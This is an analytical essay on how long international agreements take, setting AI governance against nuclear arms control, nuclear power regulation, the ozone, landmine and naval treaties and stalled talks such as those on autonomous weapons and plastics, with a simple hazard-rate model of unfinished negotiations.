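In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The three governments have not yet followed this declaration with negotiations.

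The Non-Proliferation Treaty is in better condition, since it has no expiry date and 191 states have joined it, but its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional dispute each time, this year over Iran. An estimate of how long governments take to reach an agreement does not predict how long they will keep it, which for New START was exactly fifteen years.

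### Nuclear power: national rules early, international ones late

The US had a law on civilian nuclear power before it had an industry. Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in August 1946, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to own reactors if they held a licence from the commission. The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in 1957. Britain was slower to legislate. Its first nuclear power station opened in 1956, but Parliament didn't pass a licensing law until 1959, two years after a fire at the Windscale reactor spread radioactive material across the countryside.

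Governments also settled fairly early who would pay for an accident abroad, with a Western European convention on liability in 1960 and a wider one in 1963. But each country kept control of its own safety rules. The IAEA published safety standards from 1958, which countries could ignore except in projects that the agency ran or assisted. A partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to major changes in American regulation but no treaty.

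The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did lead to treaties. These are the dates:

| Event | Date | Time since the accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl accident | 26 April 1986 | – |
| States adopt conventions on notification and assistance | 26 September 1986 | 5 months |
| Notification convention enters into force | 27 October 1986 | 6 months |
| Assistance convention enters into force | 26 February 1987 | 10 months |
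| States adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety | 17 June 1994 | 8.1 years |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety enters into force | 24 October 1996 | 10.5 years |

Countries on both sides of the Cold War agreed on two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident, which is fast for any treaty. The conventions addressed an obvious failure. The Soviet government had announced nothing for more than two days, until monitors at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The notification convention obliges a state to warn others when an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border. The assistance convention sets out how to ask for help and offer it, but doesn't require states to provide it. Neither convention changed how countries designed or ran their reactors.

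The drafters also worked from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. They turned these into two conventions in four weeks of meetings in the summer of 1986. This is good evidence for Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to have texts ready before a crisis. It also suggests that the true interval is longer than five months, because part of the work was done beforehand.

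The Convention on Nuclear Safety took so much longer because it dealt with how governments regulate their own power stations, and in 1986 many governments would not accept binding international rules for this. Pressure returned when the Soviet bloc collapsed and Western Europeans worried about the ageing reactors to their east. An IAEA conference called for a convention in September 1991, and governments adopted one less than three years later, so the negotiation again took less time than the delay before it.

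Even then, the convention they agreed to was fairly mild. It requires members to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and to report regularly on safety for other members to review. It contains no detailed technical standards and no penalties.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety came almost forty years after the American licensing law. In that time, national regulators licensed hundreds of reactors and forced expensive changes to many of them, so a forecaster who timed only the treaty would wrongly conclude that nuclear power went ungoverned for four decades. It would be the same mistake to assume that AI developers will first face binding rules on the date of the first global treaty.

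### The complaint that regulation was too heavy

Critics of nuclear regulation have the opposite worry, that governments stalled a useful technology by regulating it too forcefully. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen described a regulatory ratchet, in which American officials kept tightening the rules, often when a plant was half built, and almost never loosened them. Builders then had to tear out finished work and pay interest on their loans during the delay. Cohen estimated that this quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation.

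If he was right, the harm was large, because the plants that utilities never built would have prevented deaths from air pollution. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions from historical and projected nuclear power*, estimated that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.84 million such deaths by replacing fossil fuels.

Researchers agree that regulation contributed to the steep rise in American construction costs, but they disagree about how much. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much less in most of the other six than in the US, and in South Korea they fell. All seven countries licensed their reactors, so strict oversight doesn't by itself make nuclear power unaffordable. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected that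 the study had left out interest during construction, which long delays increase, and that early demonstration reactors distorted the trends.

Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the American cost figures in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. Costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. These findings count against the simplest version of Cohen's case, but they don't refute him, because some of the extra supervision probably existed to satisfy regulators.

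American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose, so the rules that followed the accident can't have caused the collapse in orders, though stricter rules from the early 1970s could have contributed. Regulation probably explains a substantial minority of the rise in American costs, with badly managed projects and constantly changing designs explaining much of the rest. American policy moved closer to Cohen's view in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to set an 18-month limit for deciding on applications to build and operate new reactors.

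## Whether AI shares what shaped nuclear agreements

A growing body of research uses nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. In a review of this work, Hatz searched academic databases and the web and kept 43 papers and reports. Each was mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged with a particular nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. They address four problems:

- how societies first try to control a transformative technology, as they did after the discovery of fission in 1938
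- how rival powers handle a technology that could give one of them a decisive advantage
- which international institutions and agreements AI needs, with the IAEA as a frequent model
- how national regulators keep a dangerous industry safe, as they do with nuclear power

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology give similar reasons for doing so. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause a global catastrophe. These writers also agree on most of the differences. AI is largely software, it develops faster, companies lead its development, inspectors would find it harder to monitor, and there is nothing like the agreement about nuclear danger that followed Hiroshima.

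Hatz's main finding is that much of this research doesn't depend on AI closely resembling the bomb. Some of it borrows concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power deters the other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its AI infrastructure. Other work draws warnings, such as Ord's study of how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because secrets leak and rivals would be close behind. Early plans for international control of nuclear weapons also make similarly radical proposals for AI easier to discuss. Hatz's criteria probably favoured the main finding, since they excluded critics who reject the comparison without studying a nuclear case.

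None of these uses involves estimating how long an agreement takes. When the comparison is meant as a caution, a difference between AI and the bomb may be the lesson. In a forecast, any difference that affects the speed of agreement is a reason to trust the nuclear dates less. The forecast also depends on which nuclear episode is chosen. Hatz notes that early studies concentrated on the 1940s and that recent ones more often use the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control. A forecaster who followed that shift would have gone from the Baruch Plan, which failed, to New START, which took eleven months.

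### Two powers and no Hiroshima

Two countries lead in AI, as two once led in nuclear weapons, and this is one of the closer similarities between the two cases. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) estimates that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The US and the Soviet Union dominated nuclear weapons more fully, but Klyman and Piliero think the American and Chinese share is enough for the two countries to decide what controls to place on advanced systems.

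Having few parties can shorten talks, but it doesn't make those parties willing to negotiate. When so few governments are decisive, one unwilling leader is enough to prevent an agreement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that AI was among the subjects of President Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. A week before the meeting, however, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that both presidents seemed uninterested in slowing AI, and perhaps hostile to the idea.

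Nuclear diplomacy itself no longer has this advantage. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers" and unresolved disputes in several regions. If so, even a new nuclear treaty may take longer than Cold War treaties did.

Critics of the comparison often point out that AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima. The forum post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* adds that anyone can understand an explosion that destroys a city, while the danger from superintelligent AI is abstract and easy to dismiss as science fiction.

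AI has had no Hiroshima, but this difference probably matters less for speed than it seems to. Hiroshima made radical proposals possible for about a year, and the superpowers then took another seventeen years to agree on any limit. The partial test ban and the first Chernobyl conventions came soon after a shock, but officials had done much of the work beforehand. The lack of a similar shock for AI therefore explains why governments haven't opened talks on binding limits better than it explains how long such talks would last.

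Experts also feared the atomic bomb before anyone had seen one. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret and tried to alert governments. A study by Katja Grace, which Hatz reviews, found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. The seven years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test resemble AI's present position more than the years after Hiroshima do. Governments reached no international agreement in those seven years, but this is weak evidence because the world was at war for most of that time.

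### Whether both sides feel vulnerable

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after there was mutual vulnerability, and they apply the same view to AI. According to Hatz, they expect a broad AI agreement to remain unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would be and see a benefit in collective restraint. They also warn that a proposal that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals, as the Baruch Plan did to Moscow.

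Advanced AI could make both sides vulnerable. For example, each might be able to sabotage the other's data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, or might lose control of its own systems. Nuclear danger was easier to recognise, because governments could see a test or a missile launch and their experts didn't dispute what a warhead would do. With AI, leaders can still believe that their engineers will keep control and that their data centres are secure. Both sides may be vulnerable well before both governments believe it, and they can't negotiate on that basis until they do.

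In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a less demanding agreement. The US and China would declare any training run above a certain size and let monitors check it, but neither would have to stop. Each would get some warning of what the other was building. Daley thinks this could appeal to both if they expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and avoiding an emergency effort to catch up matters more to them than secrecy. A country that expected its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join.

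That suggests Boudreaux's condition applies mainly to agreements that limit what the leading powers can do. The IAEA required little of either superpower and could be created without meeting it. The absence of mutual vulnerability is therefore a strong reason to expect a cap on AI capabilities to take a long time, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of an agreement to exchange warnings.

### Companies own the technology

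Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies build almost all advanced AI. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says the American state was a "sovereign owner" in the Manhattan Project but is a "mere tenant" in its current AI programme.

AI companies also expect large profits. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) mentions an estimate that AI is worth $14 quadrillion, more than a century of the world's current output. The figure deserves the caution Poneman gives it, but even a far smaller one would give investors a strong reason to oppose limits. Cold War negotiators did not face this obstacle, because warheads had no mass market.

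In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) finds the nuclear analogy helpful in showing the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. She compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide almost alone to release a model that other people might use to cause great harm. But any harm from a model would come later, through its users, and there is no nuclear equivalent of a public release.

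Gibbons is more critical of the Manhattan Project as a model for policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that such analogies are misdirecting policy and that the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The choice of analogy could therefore affect the pace of agreement, because officials who think they are repeating the Manhattan Project will want to finish first, while those who have the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind may want to negotiate.

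Private ownership of AI is not much of a legal obstacle to an agreement. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and Daley's scheme would use national law to bind laboratories and cloud providers. American companies have operated nuclear reactors under federal licences since the 1950s. In this respect AI resembles nuclear power more than nuclear weapons. However, American nuclear law came before the industry, while AI companies were already large when governments began to regulate them.

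Governments must pass and enforce national rules before they can promise other countries that their companies will comply, which adds a stage to reaching an agreement. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, and that international frameworks should come afterwards. If governments follow that order, the time they need for domestic law will add to the time it takes to reach a treaty.

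Company leaders can also push in the other direction. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). But the companies still compete, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and President Trump opposed the idea. Few of these executives seem likely to slow down alone, so their statements are better evidence that they would accept an agreement than that they will bring one about.

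### Inspecting chips and copying software

Chips are physical objects, so inspecting them seems far more feasible than inspecting software. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification that Hatz covers, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as the problems arms control inspectors have already solved, if the agreement focuses on things inspectors can check, especially chips, and governments develop the methods and institutions in advance.

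Daley describes how an AI agreement might be verified. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and governments could require the centres to record how they use their chips. Future chips might prove cryptographically what kind of work they had done without revealing the details of a training run. A joint office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

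Sastry and colleagues, who also favour governing AI through its hardware, concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. They add that once a developer releases a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people can copy them without the chips that produced them. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data.

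These objections don't apply equally to every agreement:

| What an agreement limits | What inspectors could check | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large training runs | Chips, data centres, power supplies and records of use | Hidden or smuggled chips, and methods that need fewer of them |
| The spread of finished models | The developer's security before release | Anyone can copy a model after release |
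| Harmful or military uses | Little without access to the system and its users | The same system can do harmless work |

AI differs most from nuclear technology in the last row. A country with ordinary power reactors has no need to enrich uranium to bomb grade or extract plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors know which activities are suspicious. Klyman and Piliero see no such distinction in AI, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

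Baker's case is therefore fairly strong for large training runs and weak for the rest. Even for training runs, hardware may not give governments control for long. In AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China. They expect the few companies that dominate chip production to eventually lose their lead, and better algorithms could reduce the number of chips developers need. An agreement that relied on counting chips would have to be revised as these changes occurred.

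Better monitoring can also make an agreement harder to accept. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other's weaknesses. For AI, he expects these difficulties to reinforce one another. Inspectors ask for more access, which reveals more about the laboratory's methods, so the laboratory's government restricts access. That leaves some doubt about cheating, which domestic opponents of the deal use to demand more inspections. Better AI tools for analysing the data would help detect violations, but they would also extract more secrets from the same records.

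The 1963 dispute over test inspections shows that a technical improvement might settle little of this. Daley stresses that experts calculated neither the Soviet offer of three inspections a year nor the American demand for seven. In an invented example, if instruments recorded 100 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. Real inspectors would have chosen better, but no quota of that size could have removed the doubt, so each government had to decide how much doubt to accept.

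AI negotiators would also have to agree on what to verify, whereas missile negotiators could begin by counting missiles. Anthropic has said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but it has not answered those questions, according to a commentary published by the National University of Singapore. Unlike New START, a first AI agreement would have no inspection system to copy, so the nine years START I took are probably the better guide for any agreement that needs intrusive checks. Governments could shorten that time by testing verification methods before talks open, as Baker recommends.

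### General-purpose technologies as the rival class

Kahn and Horowitz would drop the nuclear comparison and treat AI as a general-purpose technology, for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear fission, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. It has no input that a few governments can keep from everyone else, as they can with plutonium and enriched uranium. And its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a single crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position. They call the non-proliferation regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

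Electricity shows the kind of governance to expect for this class. No single treaty has ever governed it, and separate bodies set its rules and standards over several decades. An international congress in Paris agreed on units such as the volt and the ampere in 1881. Britain passed a law on electricity supply in 1882, the year Thomas Edison's power station in lower Manhattan began serving customers. American insurers, engineers and electrical companies published a common safety code in 1897. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which still writes technical standards, was founded in 1906. The US Congress began regulating wholesale sales of power between states only in 1935.

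On this view, AI will get national laws and technical standards early, followed by decades of separate rules for fields such as medicine, banking and weapons. Kahn and Horowitz think this is also the better policy, since governments already have rules for almost every field in which people might use AI and can update those rules.

That seems a good forecast for most uses of AI, but it is little help in predicting an agreement to restrain the most advanced systems. A badly wired house in Chicago didn't endanger anyone in London, so governments had little reason to restrain one another's use of electricity. We would expect no electricity treaty whether governments agree quickly or slowly when they do need one, so the lack of one is barely evidence of their speed (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

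The institutions that Kahn and Horowitz recommend are not always faster either. One of their models, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, took nine years to negotiate, from 1973 to 1982, and another twelve to enter into force. Governments negotiated the founding treaty of another, the International Civil Aviation Organization, in about five weeks in late 1944, but that was 41 years after the first powered flight.

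Klyman and Piliero also consider AI too widespread for nuclear-style control, but they look for precedents among agreements that limit behaviour rather than technology. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, though neither could stop the other from acquiring the tools to do so. Klyman and Piliero want a similar pledge on using AI in influence operations. Such a pledge needs no ratification and could come quickly, but it may not last. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the cyber pledge.

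Kahn and Horowitz view AI as an ordinary technology, but they acknowledge that superintelligence is the main exception. They accept that it could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. If they are right that AI's value will keep rising gradually, a small lead wouldn't become a monopoly, which would meet one of Daley's conditions for an exchange of warnings. Their best argument against the nuclear comparison would then also be a reason to expect some agreement between the US and China.

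### The case for the nuclear comparison

Defenders of the comparison mostly use nuclear history to show that agreement is possible. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, wrote in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Time, 2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Days later, The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, published a longer statement calling on the US and China to start negotiations. They cited the restriction of nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer as proof that leaders can do difficult things.

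These examples show that rival powers can agree, but not how often or how quickly they do. The list contains only successes, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came 78 years after armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale. The Elders ask for less than many campaigners do. They want common safety standards and say that the goal of cooperation is not to slow progress. The closest nuclear counterpart to what they want is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which is fairly mild.

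Henry A. Kissinger's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) cites another kind of success, the decades without any use of nuclear weapons in war, which few people in 1945 would have thought possible. The nuclear powers did not achieve this through a treaty banning use, which suggests that restraint doesn't always have to wait for a formal agreement. But each nuclear power feared retaliation, and a company or government that trains a more powerful model faces no such immediate deterrent.

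A better defence comes from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), which argues that competing superpowers accepted arms reductions because each gained stability in return, and that the same logic could reduce unsafe AI development. The two sides don't need to trust each other, but each needs to see that the other is complying. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* objects that a freeze fails as soon as one party suspects another of cheating. It favours crisis communication between the major powers and measures that each side would want whatever the other did, such as human control over lethal force.

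The nuclear record is most encouraging for agreements of that sort. Perry World House sees more potential for cooperation on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than in other areas of either field, and says concern about AI has already led to some modest progress. These measures don't restrict most AI development, so they are easier to accept but wouldn't slow it.

Some experts think the nuclear comparison is too optimistic for firmer limits on AI. *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that building a nuclear-style institution fast enough to keep up with AI is likely "a pipe dream", given how slowly arms control developed. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating Cold War arms treaties. That seems right for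 a general slowdown, because Washington and Moscow could limit missiles without giving up commercial income and could use satellites to count most of what they had limited. A slowdown agreement would therefore probably take longer than the three years or so that many nuclear negotiations took, though an exchange of warnings might take about that long.

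## Fast agreements, failed talks and the error of counting only successes

Governments have argued about climate change and nuclear weapons for so long that everyone has heard of the arguments. People tend to forget a problem that governments settled quickly, so anyone looking for a familiar precedent will usually find a slow one. Three less familiar agreements came much faster, at least when timed from a late starting point:

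| Agreement | Early start | Years to signature | Late start | Time to signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | First scientific warning (June 1974) | 13.2 | Talks on the protocol open (December 1986) | 9 months |
| Landmine ban | International campaign begins (October 1992) | 5.2 | Canada proposes a date for signing (October 1996) | 14 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | A US senator calls for naval limits (December 1920) | 1.1 | Conference opens (November 1921) | 12 weeks |

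### Why they were fast

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The next few years were much like the early years of climate diplomacy. According to UNEP, estimates of the likely damage varied widely from year to year, and opponents used this to cast doubt on the whole theory. CFC makers ran full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

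In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains, gave them a legal framework for negotiating limits on CFCs. The convention itself set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a history from the Canadian research institute IISD, names the hole and the 1974 research as the catalysts for agreement. The hole surely added urgency, but governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole.

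Giving up CFCs was also fairly cheap. Spray cans could use other propellants, and the US had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Substitutes for refrigeration were less advanced, but DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. So the protocol helped bring about the substitutes that made compliance affordable.

Free-riding was less attractive than it is with climate change. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and American officials calculated that the US would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. The Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0, under the same two-thirds rule that helped keep the US out of Kyoto. The protocol at first required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s,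 but governments tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the ozone treaties with helping to prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year, so a quick agreement can also be effective.

The landmine ban was quick because its supporters stopped trying to get every government to agree. In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that operates by consensus, agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a full ban. Full participants in the final conference had to accept a total ban as the goal, and they could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The US wanted exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when other governments refused. 122 states signed the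 treaty in December 1997.

The US, Russia and China have never joined the treaty banning landmines. Most of its members could give up landmines without much military disadvantage, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave after it invaded Ukraine.

The Washington Naval Treaty did include the leading powers of its day. In February 1922, the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The First World War had ended more than three years earlier, but their arms race had continued. Leicht attributes the treaty to a shift in political incentives, because Britain could no longer afford the race and the US had little need for more ships. It's easy to say after any agreement that incentives must have shifted, so this explanation helps forecasters only if they can see the signs beforehand. The signs were visible in 1921, when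 Britain owed huge war debts and Congress was reluctant to pay for the US navy's building programme.

The treaty also gives some reason to think that a country which is behind will sometimes agree to lock in a rival's lead. Japan accepted three tons of battleship for every five that the US and Britain each kept. In return, the US and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan's leaders also knew that the US could outbuild them by far more than five to three if the race continued. But Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936.

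### The attempts that treaty lists leave out

A forecaster who used only these three cases would make the opposite mistake from one who used only climate and nuclear weapons. Adding every other signed treaty wouldn't fix this, because a list of treaties leaves out attempts that failed or are still under way. Statisticians call an attempt censored if it had not succeeded when the record was taken. We know only that it takes longer than the time observed so far.

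The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are an important unfinished case for AI. Governments have held these talks within the CCW since 2014. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called for a ban by 2026. The same year, the CCW's members told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiating, and a year later more than 70 did.

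Supporters of an AI weapons treaty hoped the CCW's review conference in November 2026 would mandate negotiations. Seven governments had asked for 25 days of talks and a draft treaty in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a Peruvian diplomat's slower compromise of 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN.

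The US and Russia would not accept even the compromise. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already covered the weapons. The conference therefore told the experts to spend 2027 and 2028 writing an agreement and left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss diplomat who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

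The attempt to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons is hard to time. More than twelve years have passed since the first meeting of experts, but formal treaty negotiations have not begun, so a table of negotiating times would omit this case. Supporters could leave the CCW, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions, and would probably get a treaty sooner, but they would probably lose the US and Russia, whose weapons they most want to restrict.

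Treaty lists also leave out the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments signed that convention in April 1972, less than three years after Britain proposed a draft, and it counts as a quick success although it has no inspection system. Talks on a protocol to verify it began in 1995 and collapsed after six and a half years, when the US rejected the chair's draft in July 2001. The US argued that inspectors would put the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories at risk without catching cheats.

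The plastics talks had a much more promising start. In March 2022, according to UNEP, governments decided to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution and hoped to finish by the end of 2024. IISD's *Summary report, 25 November* (2024) records that they scheduled five sessions, but the fifth ended without a treaty. Two years later, they are still divided over whether to limit plastic production. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that about 100 countries want the treaty to address production, while the US, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit.

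The plastics treaty talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and their chair, Julio Cordano, thinks a deal is possible then, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). He has offered delegates wording that would exclude production from the treaty. If they accept it, the talks will be recorded as a success that took a little over four years from the first session, and the record won't show that many governments gave up what they most wanted.

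UNEP organised both the ozone and the plastics talks, so the institution can't explain the difference in speed. The cost to producers probably explains more of it. Chemical companies could expect to sell replacements for CFCs, but oil producers have no comparable business to move into if the world uses less plastic.

### Counting the years of trying

Leaving out unfinished cases can greatly change an estimate of how long agreements take. Suppose governments attempt ten agreements. Five succeed, after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years, and the other five are still unfinished after 10 years. Someone who looked only at a list of signed treaties would find an average of 3 years, because the list omits the five unfinished attempts.

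To include the unfinished attempts, we can count all the years that governments spent trying. The successful attempts add up to 15 years and the unfinished ones to 50, which makes 65 years of trying for five agreements:

**yearly rate of agreement = 5 ÷ 65 = 0.077, or about 7.7% a year**

The yearly rate of agreement is the chance per year that an agreement not yet reached is reached. Statisticians call it a hazard rate. If it stays constant, the chance of agreement within a given time is:

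**chance of agreement within *t* years = 1 − e^(−rate × *t*)**

Here e is the constant 2.718. The chance reaches 50% when *t* is 0.693 divided by the rate, which gives a median wait of about nine years. The next table compares this with the forecast based only on the five successes, which uses a rate of 5 ÷ 15, or 33% a year.

| Years since talks opened | Chance of agreement, from successes only | Chance of agreement, from all ten attempts |
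| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 21% |
| 5 | 81% | 32% |
| 10 | 96% | 54% |
| 20 | over 99% | 79% |

The nine-year median depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate, under which talks in their ninth year are as likely to succeed in the next twelve months as talks that have just opened. The invented record doesn't fit this assumption well. Across the first five years of all ten attempts, governments reached five agreements in a combined 40 years of talks, a rate of 12.5% a year. After year five, they reached none in a combined 25 years. At a constant 7.7% a year, there would be about a 15% chance of no agreements in those 25 years, so the record can't rule out a constant rate. But half of the attempts had succeeded by year five, whereas a constant rate predicts 32%.

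The success rate can fall over time because the easy cases are settled first, leaving the hard ones. If five of the ten attempts were always going to succeed quickly and the other five were hopeless, the record would look the same. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would then be too pessimistic about new talks and much too optimistic about old ones. Twelve years without a treaty on autonomous weapons is therefore evidence that the case is hard.

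The rate can also rise. The climate negotiators met most of their deadlines, so agreement was more likely in some years than in others. A change of government or a disaster could have the same effect. A constant rate is most reasonable when such events are frequent and hard to predict, and when the forecaster has too few cases to estimate anything more complicated. Five agreements are so few that, by the usual statistical method, they are consistent with rates from about 2.5% to 18% a year, or median waits of about 28 to 4 years.

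Abandoned talks raise the further problem of when to stop counting. The talks on biological weapons inspections lasted six and a half years, but more than 31 years have passed since they opened, and there is still no protocol. Ending the count in 2001 would assume that these talks, had they continued, would have been as likely to succeed as any others, when governments stopped because success looked unlikely. To estimate how long the world waits for an agreement, it is usually better to include the years after talks end without one.

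### Which of these conditions AI has

Some advocates of an AI treaty argue that a shared goal matters more than settled technical terms. They are answering the objection that nobody can yet say which chips a treaty should track or which capabilities it should ban. They point out that trade negotiators begin with a general wish for more trade and discover each other's limits as they talk. A government may also accept a proposal it dislikes in exchange for something else, so it's too early to say that China or the US would never agree.

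These advocates' main example of failure is the pandemic agreement. In 2021 World Health Organization members agreed that they needed a binding agreement, but not on what it should achieve. The text they adopted in May 2025 contains few firm commitments and leaves each country in control of its own health system. By contrast, they say, governments broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war, and this led to a series of treaties on different parts of the problem. They think preventing unsafe superintelligence could be a similarly clear goal.

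They are right that governments can open talks without knowing the details. Japan's concession on battleships also supports the point about exchanges, since Japan got something it wanted on a different subject. But a shared goal wasn't enough in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed plans to rid the world of nuclear weapons. In the plastics talks, governments all accept the goal of ending plastic pollution but disagree on whether that requires making less plastic.

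A goal therefore seems to speed up agreement when it already makes clear what each side must give up. The landmine campaigners' goal, "ban all anti-personnel mines", left little to interpret. A ban on superintelligence would be similar in form, though negotiators would still have to define superintelligence. Terms drafted in advance can also help, as they did with the Chernobyl conventions, but only once governments want the same thing. The US and China have not yet agreed on such a goal for AI, which is probably a greater obstacle than the missing technical details.

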